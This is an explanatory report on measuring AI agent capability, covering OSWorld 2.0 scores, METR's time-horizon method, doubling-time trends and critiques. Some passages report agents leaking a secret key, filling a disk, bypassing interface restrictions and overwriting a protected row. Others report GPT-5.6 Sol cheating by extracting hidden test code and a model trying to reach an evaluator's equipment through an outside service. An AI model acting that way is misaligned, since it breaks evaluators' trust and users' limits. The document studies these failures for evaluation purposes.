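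XLANG Lab released OSWorld 2.0 in June 2026 because the original tasks had become too easy and were never much like a day's work. The new benchmark has 108 tasks, which take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent must file an expense claim. It reads the company's guide, finds the right amounts in a pile of receipts, and matches them with emails and bank records. It must also find the employee's details in an earlier report. A new email may arrive halfway through and change the claim, and the agent can resolve one inconsistency only by asking the user, who is played by another language model.

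At launch, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the tasks in full, at about $72 per task. GPT-5.5 completed 13.0%, at about $25 per task. Success rates were lower on longer tasks. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 finished between 20% and 24% of the tasks that take a person under 45 minutes, but no model in that comparison finished any that take more than 163 minutes.

The researchers concluded that basic control of the screen was no longer the main problem. The agents forgot constraints, overlooked messages that arrived while they were working, guessed when they should have asked, and submitted work without checking it. On the expense claim, an agent read the rules and compared the bank charges, but submitted a report with wrong fields and missing documents. Agents spent less than 7% of their effort on noticing and repairing their own mistakes. Dong's finding about clicks is consistent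 with this, since an agent that clicks well enough for most purposes can still miss sometimes, and even rare misses matter on a task with hundreds of actions.

Short tasks weren't reliably easy for agents either. Of the tasks that take a person less than half an hour, 44.4% were hard for the agents and only 11.1% were easy. The percentages suggest that this group had only nine tasks, so the evidence is weak. Still, the moving advertisement shows how a task that is quick for a person can be hard for an agent. *OSWorld 2.0* concludes that the link researchers had found in software work, between how long a task takes a person and how well agents do on it, carries over "only partially" to screen work.

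Some agents caused damage while carrying out their tasks. One uploaded a software project and exposed a secret access key in one of its files. Another saw that the computer had about 398 megabytes of free space, downloaded 372 megabytes of audio anyway, and filled the disk. In about a third of 216 runs, GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7 bypassed the visible interface, for example by using the browser's programming tools to read data that the page did not display. That can be a harmless shortcut, but it can also get around a deliberate restriction.

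Newer models may be more careful. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of its September 2026 model, reports an internal safety test with screen tasks selected to provoke misbehaviour. GPT-6 Astra's failure rate was 2.4%, compared with 22.0% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI designed both the test and the model, so the result needs outside confirmation.

### Why 72.6% is not three times 20.6%

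The same announcement says that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0. That score and the 20.6% from June measure different things, so the large gap between them doesn't show an equally large improvement in three months.

Each task has about 27 checkpoints on average. The 20.6% is the share of tasks in which the agent passed every checkpoint, while the 72.6% is a partial score that gives credit for each checkpoint passed. If an agent fills in an expense claim correctly except for one wrong account code, it may earn 96% in partial credit and nothing for full completion, and the company may well reject the claim. Claude Opus 4.8's partial score in June was already 54.8%, so it averaged about 43% on the tasks it did not finish.

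OpenAI also used a different set of tasks. Its score covers the "offline set", a subset of an August release that works without internet access, whereas the June result covers all 108 tasks in their original release. On OpenAI's measure, Astra's closest rival, Claude Opus 5, scored 70.2%, 2.4 points behind Astra, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7%. OpenAI labels the score as partial in its table but not in the sentence announcing it.

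OpenAI gave no full-completion score for Astra, but other systems' results allow a rough guess. The table below combines the launch results with the leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *Computer Use* and figures that Steel.dev collected from companies.

| System | Tasks completed in full (%) | Partial score (%) | Source or conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6 | 54.8 | Launch, June 2026 |
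| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.3 | 62.7 | Snorkel AI |
| Simular Sai | 28.3 | 73.0 | Reported by its maker |
| Claude Opus 5, lower entry | 31.4 | 68.3 | Snorkel AI |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 39.3 | 69.6 | Snorkel AI |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7 | 77.9 | Anthropic, with modified tasks and grading |
| Claude Opus 5, higher entry | 44.3 | 77.7 | Snorkel AI |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 72.6 | OpenAI, offline set |

Simular Sai has a higher partial score than Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 but completed 11 percentage points fewer tasks, so neither measure can be calculated from the other. Systems with partial scores close to Astra's completed between 28% and 39% of the tasks, and Astra may well be in that range. Epoch AI charts full completion on the benchmark, which is the better measure for anyone who wants to hand over a whole job.

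The share of tasks fully completed still rose quickly. Claude Opus 5 has two entries at the same effort setting, one more than double the June record and the other about 50% above it. A difference in task release or grading may explain the gap. By either entry, the best agents left more than half the tasks unfinished.

Results from November 2026 don't change this much. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra launched with a 5.5-point lead over Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam. But that is again a partial score, and graphical software is the main tool in only 34% of the benchmark's public tasks. Ellis's *OS-Omni Benchmarks AI Agents on Cross-Platform Long-Horizon Tasks* reports that agents were still well behind people on long tasks in a new test covering six kinds of system, including phones.

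### Were agents in general capable by 2025?

Anthropic's models can be used to compare screen work with coding, because the same model has a score on both. *How GPT-5.2 stacks up against Gemini 3.0 and Claude Opus 4.5* (Buntz, 2025) gives the coding score for November 2025, and gentic.news gives the coding score for Claude Opus 4.8.

| Model | OSWorld (%) | SWE-bench Verified (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 | 14.9 | 49.0 |
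| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 66.3 | 80.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, by June 2026 | 83.4 | 88.6 |

The gap between coding and screen scores shrank from 34 points to about 5, although contamination probably inflates the coding scores and the OSWorld tasks changed between the first two rows. Even so, at the end of 2025 one of the best models available failed a third of screen tasks that typically take a person two minutes. The claim that agents had become capable by then therefore fits coding agents, whose work a test suite could check, but not agents in general. Screen agents reached the human score on short tasks some months later but were still unreliable on long ones in late 2026.

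Part of the reason is that developers have to build each practice task for screen work themselves, although they can write scripts to check the results, as OSWorld does. XLANG Lab set up 31 imitation websites for 108 tasks, while any software project with a test suite comes with its own checks.

Despite the gap, an agent with a command line can use its coding skills for office work that a person would do on screen, with mixed results. On OSWorld 2.0, GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, files and direct connections to programs, and hardly needed the mouse. In a task about purchase orders, it edited the spreadsheet's underlying file directly and overwrote a protected row. Claude Opus 4.7, which worked more through the visible interface, left the row alone but overlooked one of the approvals.

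## How is the length of task an agent can complete measured, and how fast has it grown?

The usual measure is METR's time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate. Length here means the time a skilled person needs for the task. On software tasks that a program can check, the 50% time horizon grew from about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to roughly five hours by the end of 2025, and to about a working week in autumn 2026. The growth rate depends on which years are included. The newest values are the least certain, because METR has few tasks long enough that the strongest models fail them.

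A percentage score on SWE-bench or OSWorld can't show a change this large, because no single test is both easy enough for GPT-2, a model from 2019, to partly pass and hard enough to challenge a model of 2025. Kwa and colleagues introduced the time horizon in 2025 partly for this reason. It measures tasks by how long they take people, which puts a three-second question and an eight-hour project on the same scale.

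### Tasks and the people who timed them

METR's original set had 170 tasks. Of these, 66 are single steps in a developer's work that take between 1 and 30 seconds. Another 97 come from HCAST, a collection of software tasks that take from one minute to 30 hours. The last seven, from a set called RE-Bench, are research problems in machine learning, and METR counts each of them as eight hours. A program scores every task. Five examples give an idea of the range:

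| Task | Time for a skilled person |
|---|---|
| Say which of four files contains a list of commands to run | 3 seconds |
| Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia | 1 minute |
| Fix an error in the input files of a molecular simulation | 9 minutes |
| Work out from examples how to convert data to another format, and write the program | 56 minutes |
| Rewrite a tool for testing share trades to run 30 times faster on a graphics chip | 8 hours |

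The times came from professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity with about five years' experience on average. They knew the field but had not seen the task or project before. They made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total.

METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times people took in successful attempts. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours (the square root of 1 × 4), while the ordinary average is two and a half, so one very slow attempt has less influence. People succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench, and the failed attempts don't count towards the time. An "eight-hour task" therefore took about eight hours for the people who completed it, but some experienced people failed to complete it. For 21 tasks, METR had no human times and used its researchers' estimates.

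### From eight runs to a curve

Each model then attempts each task about eight times, and METR counts every run as a success or a failure. For tasks with graded scores, METR bases the pass mark on human performance. On HCAST, the pass mark is the target score people were trying to reach, and on RE-Bench, it is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. Some tasks are close variants of one another, so METR gives a task less weight if it has many variants.

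Success becomes rarer as tasks get longer, but there is no length at which a model suddenly stops succeeding. METR therefore fits a logistic curve, a smooth S-shape that runs from near-certain success to near-certain failure. It uses the logarithm of human time, so going from one minute to two counts as much as going from one hour to two. For a task that takes a person time *t*, the chance of success is

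*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>*k*</sup>)

Here *h* is the 50% time horizon, the value of *t* at which the fraction is 1/2. A large *k* means that success drops quickly once tasks get longer than *h*. The fitting procedure finds the *h* and *k* that best match the model's record of successes and failures.

The 80% time horizon comes from the same curve. For *p* to be 0.8, (*t*/*h*)<sup>*k*</sup> must equal 1/4, so the 80% horizon is *h* divided by 4<sup>1/*k*</sup>.

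Claude Opus 4.5 makes a good example because its two horizons are unusually far apart. METR's first figures for it, reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, were 4 hours 49 minutes (289 minutes) at 50% and only 27 minutes at 80%. The steepness follows from these:

(27/289)<sup>*k*</sup> = 1/4, so *k* = ln 4 / ln(289/27) ≈ 0.58

With *h* and *k* known, the formula gives a success rate for any length of task:

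| Human time | Fitted success rate |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 88% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |
| 40 hours | 22% |

Fixing the faulty discount in the shop program was perhaps ten minutes' work for a programmer, and on this curve Opus 4.5 would fail at a task of that length about one time in eight. It would also succeed at more than a fifth of tasks that take a person a week, although METR had almost no tasks of that length and the last row is an extrapolation. A model with a 50% horizon of five hours may therefore fail at shorter tasks and succeed at longer ones.

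For most models, Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. For Opus 4.5 it was almost eleven times shorter, at 27 minutes, which The Decoder noted was about the same as older models had reached. The 50% horizon was therefore little help to somebody choosing a model for half-hour jobs. A typical model with a fivefold gap has a *k* of about 0.86. With that *k* and the same 50% horizon, Opus 4.5 would have had an 80% horizon of 58 minutes.

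The curve is also much flatter than the simple calculation for AutoGPT would predict. With a constant failure rate, an agent that completes half of all 289-minute tasks would complete 87% of one-hour tasks and 32% of eight-hour ones, and would have an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes. Opus 4.5 did worse than that on the short tasks and better on the long ones, probably because some short tasks are hard for a model and some long ones are easy.

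An 80% success rate is about the highest at which the method can reliably measure a time horizon. Taken literally, the fitted curve would put Opus 4.5's 95% horizon at about two minutes, but Kwa and colleagues wrote that their set of tasks was too small to measure success rates that high with confidence. At 95%, a few faulty or ambiguous short tasks could change the result substantially.

### How uncertain each value is

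METR estimates its uncertainty by checking how much the result would change with a different selection of tasks. It draws families of tasks at random from its set, then tasks within those families, then runs of those tasks, and fits the curve again. It repeats this 10,000 times, and the middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval. The first estimate for Opus 4.5 was nearly five hours, with an upper limit of over 20 hours. METR attributed the high upper limit to its limited test data.

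These errors mostly affect all models in the same direction. Tasks that take humans the same time can differ greatly in difficulty for a model, so a set that happens to contain easy ones raises every model's horizon. Kwa and colleagues were therefore more confident in the slope of the trend than in the horizon of any one model. For the same reason, METR can be fairly sure that one model is better than another even when their intervals overlap.

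### The series from 2019 to 2026

In January 2026 METR (2026) replaced its original measurements with Time Horizon 1.1, which uses the same method on a larger set of tasks. Opus 4.5's horizon rose from 289 to 320 minutes, and its interval narrowed, with the upper limit falling from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate. The table gives intervals only for the newest models, where they matter most.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | Uncertainty | Task set |
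|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | – | Original |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | – | 1.1, January 2026 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | – | 1.1, January 2026 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 110 minutes | – | Original |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | – | 1.1, January 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 minutes | Up to about 21 hours | Original |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | Up to about 12 hours | 1.1, January 2026 |
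| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours | 1.1, after a correction |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | At least 16 hours | At the edge of what the tasks can measure | 1.1, after a correction |

The hours are working hours, so 16 hours is two working days. The series also has gaps. METR says on its running list, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that it has limited capacity and may skip some releases.

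The horizon grew by a factor of 61 from GPT-4 to GPT-5, which is about 5.9 doublings. OpenAI released the two models 877 days apart, so it doubled about every 148 days, or a little under five months.

### Three doubling times

METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against the model's release date and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time. For 2019 to early 2025, Kwa and colleagues got 207 days, with an interval of 166 to 240. The 80% horizon doubled at almost the same rate, every 204 days. With the January 2026 measurements, METR got shorter doubling times of 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024.

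Over a year, a doubling time of 207 days multiplies the horizon by 3.4, one of 131 days by 6.9, and one of 89 days by 17. At those rates, Opus 4.5's horizon of 320 minutes would grow to about 18, 37 or 92 hours in a year.

All three figures can be right for their own period if progress sped up. A line that starts in 2019 averages the slow early years with the fast recent ones, while a line that starts in 2024 leaves the slow years out. The same thing happens when the stretch between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5 is divided up:

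| From | To | Days | Doublings | Days per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 713 | 4.1 | 174 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-5 | 164 | 1.8 | 89 |
| GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 109 | 0.6 | 188 |
| GPT-4 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 986 | 6.5 | 151 |

Over a few months, the apparent speed of progress depends mostly on which two models are compared, so it seems to double in the second row and fall again in the third. METR's fitted lines use more models and are steadier, but a line that starts in 2024 still uses fewer models than one that starts in 2019, and a larger share of them are recent models with wide intervals.

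Kwa and colleagues had already seen signs of an acceleration in their own data. OpenAI's o3 was further above the long-run trend than chance would easily explain, and the models of 2024 alone gave a doubling time of 143 days. Reasoning models and large-scale reinforcement learning on code arrived in 2024 and are a plausible cause of an acceleration in coding agents from that year, though the timing alone doesn't prove it.

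The measured growth rate also depends on the choice of tasks. When Kwa and colleagues applied the method to SWE-bench Verified, they got a doubling time of about 70 days, compared with 143 days on their own tasks. The human times for SWE-bench are developers' estimates of how long an engineer who already knew the project would need. Kwa and colleagues suspected that these estimates are too low for the easier problems. If so, the horizons of early models, which could solve only easy problems, would be too short, and the later improvement would look too steep.

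METR likewise warned in January that its trend was "somewhat sensitive to task composition". It had not run pre-2023 models on the new tasks, so it couldn't directly compare the two versions' growth rates over the whole period. Some of the change from 207 days to 89 days may therefore come from the new tasks, though much of it comes from leaving out the earlier years.

### Running out of long tasks

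METR needs tasks that a model usually fails in order to find the task length at which its success rate falls to one half. In 2025 it had enough of them. But in a progress report for February 2026, METR (2026) noted that the tasks behind the original calculation mostly took its human contractors eight hours or less. The January version had 31 tasks of eight hours or longer, but METR had timed people on only five of them, and the lengths of the other 26 were estimates.

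Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, a week after METR published the January version. METR's estimate for the model was about 12 hours, twice that for the previous leader, GPT-5.2, which was two months older. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the interval around this estimate ran from 5 to 66 hours. Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so the results gave little evidence of its limit. "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it," wrote METR's David Rein. Lee concluded that Opus 4.6 was clearly better than earlier models, but that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of those months was real.

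The lower and upper limits are so far apart because there were too few failures to show where the success rate falls to 50%. Suppose a model solves 70% of the tasks that take a person eight hours, and METR has hardly any longer ones. If the curve's steepness, *k*, is 0.58, it would cross 50% at about 34 hours, compared with about 21 hours if *k* is 0.86. The steepness has to be estimated from shorter tasks, and a few lucky or unlucky runs can change the result by many hours.

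These estimates also depend on how METR fits the data. In March 2026 it corrected its calculation, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. A full 20% cut would lower Opus 4.5's horizon from 320 minutes to 256, which is about a third of a doubling, or one month of progress at the fastest of the three rates. The average doubling time from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5 would lengthen only from 151 days to 159. The correction matters for comparing two models released close together, but hardly changes the overall trend. Figures from January 2026 also aren't quite comparable with those from the following months.

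By May the set of tasks had reached its limit. METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, at the upper edge of what the tasks could measure, and cautioned that measurements at that level were noisy. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* reported that reactions to the result on social media included the claim that AI was now "taking off". But "at least 16 hours" can't be used to calculate a doubling time, because the true figure might be 17 hours or 70 hours.

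### Three answers for GPT-5.6 Sol

The next problem was cheating. On 26 June 2026 METR published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had sometimes got the answers by breaking into the test. According to Notes from the Circus' *The Automated Understudy*, the model had hidden exploits in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests, and had extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR calculated the 50% horizon in three ways:

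| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures | About 11.3 hours |
| Leave them out | About 71 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours |

The highest value is at least 24 times the lowest. The curve is so flat that a model can produce such a spread without cheating in most of its runs. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take a person 16 hours, and it succeeds honestly in three, fails honestly in three and cheats in four. If cheating counts as failure, the success rate is 30%. If METR leaves those runs out, it is three in six, or 50%, and if cheating counts as success, it is 70%. On a curve with the same slope as Opus 4.5's, those rates would put the 50% horizon at about 4, 16 or 69 hours.

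The lowest value, which counts cheating as failure, is the most relevant to a company that wants working software, since a program that only passes its tests is useless to it. But this value probably understates what the model could have done, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly if cheating had been impossible. If the model cheats mainly when it is stuck, leaving out the runs where it cheated makes the horizon too long, because this removes attempts that would otherwise have failed. The highest value counts cheating as success, so it treats skill at breaking into a test as skill at the task itself. People who worry about attacks may want to know how good the model is at breaking into tests, but hours of software work are not a suitable measure of that.

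METR chose none of the three numbers, and wrote, "we do not consider any of these numbers to represent a robust measurement". In July the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that every model it had examined for cheating had attempted it. One ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach the institute's test equipment. Models may well get better at cheating on tasks as they get better at solving them, since the same training can reward both.

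### METR's study of November 2026

On 20 November 2026 METR published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The study covers publicly available models and concentrates on abilities that might speed up AI research. It adds some tasks estimated to take people far longer than those in the original set, and others that are more open-ended.

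The exponential trend continued on tasks with checkable answers. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) reports, citing The Information, that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. That is about 110 days, between METR's January figures of 131 and 89 days.

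METR's first chart, published in 2025, gave a doubling time of about seven months, so the November result of 3.6 months is a large acceleration from that trend. It roughly continues the more recent trend, because the later figure for models released since 2023 is close to four months. News reports wrongly attributed a four-month doubling time to the original chart, which made it look as if almost nothing had changed.

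Longer tasks were the obvious remedy for a test that had become too easy, but it is harder to measure how long they take people. If METR had three people attempt each of 30 week-long tasks, it would need 3,600 hours of skilled work, more than it used to time its entire original set, and many of those attempts would fail and provide no time. Estimating the times takes much less work, but any error carries over into the measured horizon. If the longest tasks would take people half as long as METR estimates, a model with a measured horizon of a week would have a true horizon closer to half a week. At 3.6 months per doubling, the model's successors would make up that difference within four months. The measured growth rate would also be wrong if the error grew with the length of the tasks, but not if it stayed the same over time.

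METR also gave the models tasks that require judgment, and they did badly on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two such tasks. In the first, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the second, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

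Both tasks resemble parts of a researcher's job, which includes deciding which experiments are worth running and recognising a weak argument before building a project on it. The philosophy result is easier to interpret because it compares models with people on the same task. The verdict on the test designs depends on how demanding METR's staff were, and it is hard to interpret without knowing how often they would call a human colleague's first draft useful. Rating the designs only as useful or not useful also doesn't show how close the best ones came.

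The gap probably reflects how models learn, since reinforcement learning is harder to apply to tasks where no program can check the answer, such as choosing a new research direction. Sayash Kapoor, one of the Princeton critics of the 2023 pause letter, told MIT Technology Review that he wasn't surprised the models fell short on open-ended tasks. He welcomed METR's move towards more creative tests and thought much more work was needed.

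A horizon of a week therefore applies to a particular kind of work, and even checkable research tasks can be much harder for agents in practice. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of the company's own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. This suggests a 50% horizon of a few hours at most for that research.

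## Is the trend a sound measure, and have forecasts based on it come true?

METR's trend is a sound but rough measure of progress on software tasks that a program can check. Individual estimates can be off by a factor of two or more, and the trend is a poor guide to whether agents can work dependably or do jobs outside software. Forecasters mostly overestimated AI benchmark results in 2025 and underestimated the time horizon in 2026.

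### Does human time measure difficulty?

Marcus and Ernest Davis, in *The latest AI scaling graph* (2025), praised the care that went into METR's tasks but considered human time an arbitrary scale. How long people take to count the words in a passage depends almost entirely on its length, and how long they take to answer a question depends on how well they know the subject. Marcus and Davis thought that someone could assemble two reasonable sets of such tasks, one averaging 30 seconds and the other 20 minutes, and that GPT-4 would get half of each right. Its horizon would then depend on who had picked the tasks. They also asked where songwriting belonged on the graph, since Bob Dylan wrote some songs in an afternoon and Leonard Cohen worked on "Hallelujah" on and off for five years.

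METR doesn't name its critics in its published answers to criticism, but one of its studies tests whether tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI models. A time horizon makes sense only where they are. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) checked this on nine existing benchmarks, where the data allowed, by measuring how much a model's odds of success fall when the time a task takes people doubles. If the odds fell by a factor of less than 1.28 for most models, METR considered the link too weak and left the benchmark out of its main comparison.

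| Kind of task | 50% time horizon, early 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Software, science questions, competition mathematics | 50 to 200 minutes or more | Doubled every 2–6 months |
| Websites and desktop programs | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Tesla's self-driving software | Measured by a different method | Doubled about every 20 months |
| Questions about videos | None that means anything | – |

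Marcus and Davis were right about videos. Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 81.7% of questions about videos under two minutes long and 67.4% about videos lasting 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that trend would put its 50% point at more than 1,000 minutes of video, which isn't a meaningful measure of ability. The price of a freelance programming job didn't predict whether OpenAI's o1 could do it either, which surprised METR because price should roughly follow hours of work. But human time predicted success well on METR's own software tasks, so the scale isn't arbitrary there.

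The computer-use scores came from OSWorld and WebArena. Agents' time horizon was about 100 minutes on software tasks and some 50 times shorter, or about two minutes, on computer-use tasks. A factor of 50 is 5.6 doublings, or 23 months at four months per doubling, which is consistent with METR's estimate that computer use was about two years behind software work. The estimate is rough because METR had only overall scores for OSWorld and had to assume how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

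The time horizon for on-screen tasks was two minutes in March 2025. If it had kept doubling every four months, it would have reached about 27 minutes by June 2026. That month, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 finished only 20–24% of the OSWorld 2.0 tasks that take a person under 45 minutes. The horizon therefore seems to have grown more slowly, unless OSWorld 2.0 tasks are harder than tasks of the same length on the old benchmark.

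### The flat stretch from 2 to 30 minutes

Even within software, the time a task takes humans may predict its difficulty well at some lengths and badly at others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) of Berkeley's statistics department looked for this in METR's public data on 228 tasks and 26 models.

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. In a simple version, for model *j* and a task that takes a person time *t*,

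log-odds of success = α<sub>j</sub> − β log<sub>2</sub> *t*

where α<sub>j</sub> is the model's ability and β is the penalty for each doubling. Nguyen and Fithian replaced log<sub>2</sub> *t* with a flexible curve, *f*(log<sub>2</sub> *t*), which can rise or stay level and has the same shape for all 26 models. In a second version, they also estimated a separate difficulty for each task from the record of which models solved it. Examiners do much the same when they work out students' ability and the difficulty of questions from one set of answers. Human time then serves only to predict that difficulty.

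The fitted curve is close to a straight line at most task lengths but nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes. Tasks that took people 25 minutes were barely more difficult for the models than tasks that took people three. Growth from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier to achieve than growth from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look equal on METR's graph.

A flexible curve can fit noise in the data, so Nguyen and Fithian tested theirs on task families they had left out of the fitting. Both versions beat the straight line on all 12 of their accuracy measures. Most of the gain came from GPT-4-era models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the old and new curves are nearly the same.

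GPT-4's time horizon was near the bottom of the flat stretch, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, at 60 minutes, was beyond it. Within that stretch, a small gain in ability could raise a model's horizon from a few minutes to half an hour. An increase from 4 minutes to 15 is nearly two doublings, yet it hardly changed a model's chance of success at tasks of any length. The growth from half an hour to five hours during 2025 is better evidence than the earlier growth that agents could do harder work.

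The correction affects the minutes more than the trend. Nguyen and Fithian also plotted each model's estimated ability without converting it to time. After rescaling, the leading models' abilities almost matched METR's published horizons. METR's straight line thus seems to have tracked ability fairly well but given unreliable minutes for the models of 2023 and 2024. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth, but they warn that longer tasks may bring another flat or steep stretch. METR's newest measurements depend on such tasks.

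### The people METR timed and the tasks it gave them

In *Against the METR graph* (2026), Witkin focuses on how METR collected its data. He starts with the differences METR itself listed between its tasks and real work. In METR's tasks, a program can score every task, one mistake rarely ruins everything, and only the agent changes the environment. METR also rated its tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, and on the messier half no model of early 2025 succeeded more than 30% of the time. Witkin thinks METR should have made this its headline result.

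METR accepts much of this criticism. In January, METR (2026) published a list of the measure's limitations by one of the original paper's main authors. He explained that companies can train models on any task a program can grade. To write such tasks without overstating the models' abilities, METR would have to make them more realistic than the companies' own training exercises. Whether a trend on tidy tasks deserves so much attention is still disputed.

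Witkin also suspected that models had seen some of the answers. He could identify 35 of the 46 families of HCAST tasks in the original set. Eleven of them had public solutions, and in another ten the tasks themselves were public. METR (2026) checked this in March and found that about 15% of its enlarged set is public, and that leaving those tasks out usually changes a model's 50% horizon by no more than 5–10%. Claude Opus 4.6 was the exception, with its horizon falling from almost 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of that drop came from removing the five RE-Bench research problems in the enlarged set. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR attributed the drop to the small number of long tasks.

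The same weakness affected the estimates for earlier models. *How to game the METR plot* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, counted 14 tasks in the range that mattered most for the leading models of 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 60% of the tasks of one to two hours and none of those of two to four hours. The fitted curve gave it a horizon of 59 minutes.

Witkin's most serious criticism concerns the people whose completion times set the scale. METR recruited the HCAST engineers mainly through its employees' professional contacts, and each task had about three successful completion times on average. METR also paid by the hour, which Witkin thought gave people a reason to be slow. But the bonuses he describes counteract that incentive. For an engineer paid $100 an hour on a task that people finish in four hours on average, an extra hour brought in $100, while the fastest person to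 succeed got a $400 bonus. Working slowly therefore made financial sense only for someone with little chance of being fastest.

METR agrees that the times are rough. Top engineers would be faster than the people it recruited. Using an ordinary average instead of the geometric mean would raise the time estimates by about 25%, and counting failed attempts would raise them too. METR's March analysis found that 80% of individual times lie within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of its staff's estimates within a factor of four. Because the times are so noisy, the longest ones are likely to be overestimates. METR guessed that correcting for this would cut the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but it couldn't rule out any cut from zero to 60%.

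Such errors distort the growth rate only if they grow with task length, and even then not by much over the whole series. METR's tasks span a factor of roughly 10,000 in length, or 13.3 doublings. If METR estimated the shortest tasks correctly but put the longest at twice their true length, the true span would be 12.3 doublings, and a doubling time of 207 days would become 224.

Over a short period, the same error matters far more. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon grew from 60 to 320 minutes in 273 days, doubling 2.4 times, or once every 113 days. If the 320 minutes should be 160, it doubled only 1.4 times, or once every 193 days. Tom Cunningham, who works at METR, raised this problem with the apparent acceleration of 2025, because METR had measured human times for few of its longest tasks. Witkin's criticism therefore does little to undermine the claim of exponential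 growth since 2019, but it is a much stronger objection to claims that growth has recently sped up.

### What a 50% success rate leaves out

When METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more in May 2026, Marcus objected that the alarmed reactions had overlooked the success rate. Tasks that are too easy for a model when the required success rate is 50% still leave it plenty of room to improve at 80% or 95%, and he considers unreliability these systems' main weakness.

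METR had made a similar point in January, noting that some work needs a success rate of 98% or more. To measure 99% horizons, it would need about 300 very different tasks at each length, and far fewer than 1% of those tasks could contain errors. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

The usefulness of a 50% success rate depends on how quickly a person can check the result. Suppose an agent succeeds half the time at a job that takes an employee five hours. If the employee spends 30 minutes checking each result and redoes the failures, the job takes three hours of their time on average. If checking takes three hours, the average rises to five and a half, which is longer than doing the job without the agent.

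METR's estimates of the 80% horizon, which seems to partly answer Marcus's objection, are less reliable than its estimates of the 50% horizon. As a test, METR changed every failure by Opus 4.6 on tasks under 15 minutes to a success. Although this could only improve the model's results, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to over two hours. The fitted curve has only two adjustable numbers, so a few failures on easy tasks flatten all of it, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% one.

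Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simpler curve that comes with an explanation. In his model, an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of the time a person would need. Its success rate then decays as a radioactive substance does:

*p*(*t*) = 2<sup>−*t*/*h*</sup>

Here *h*, the 50% horizon, is the agent's half-life. This would explain why an agent that can do one day's work may fail at two. If it has a 50% chance of finishing the first day's work, it has a 25% chance of finishing both days' work. The 80% horizon is *h* × ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 0.322*h*, and the 99% horizon is about *h*/70. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough to 0.322 given the noise.

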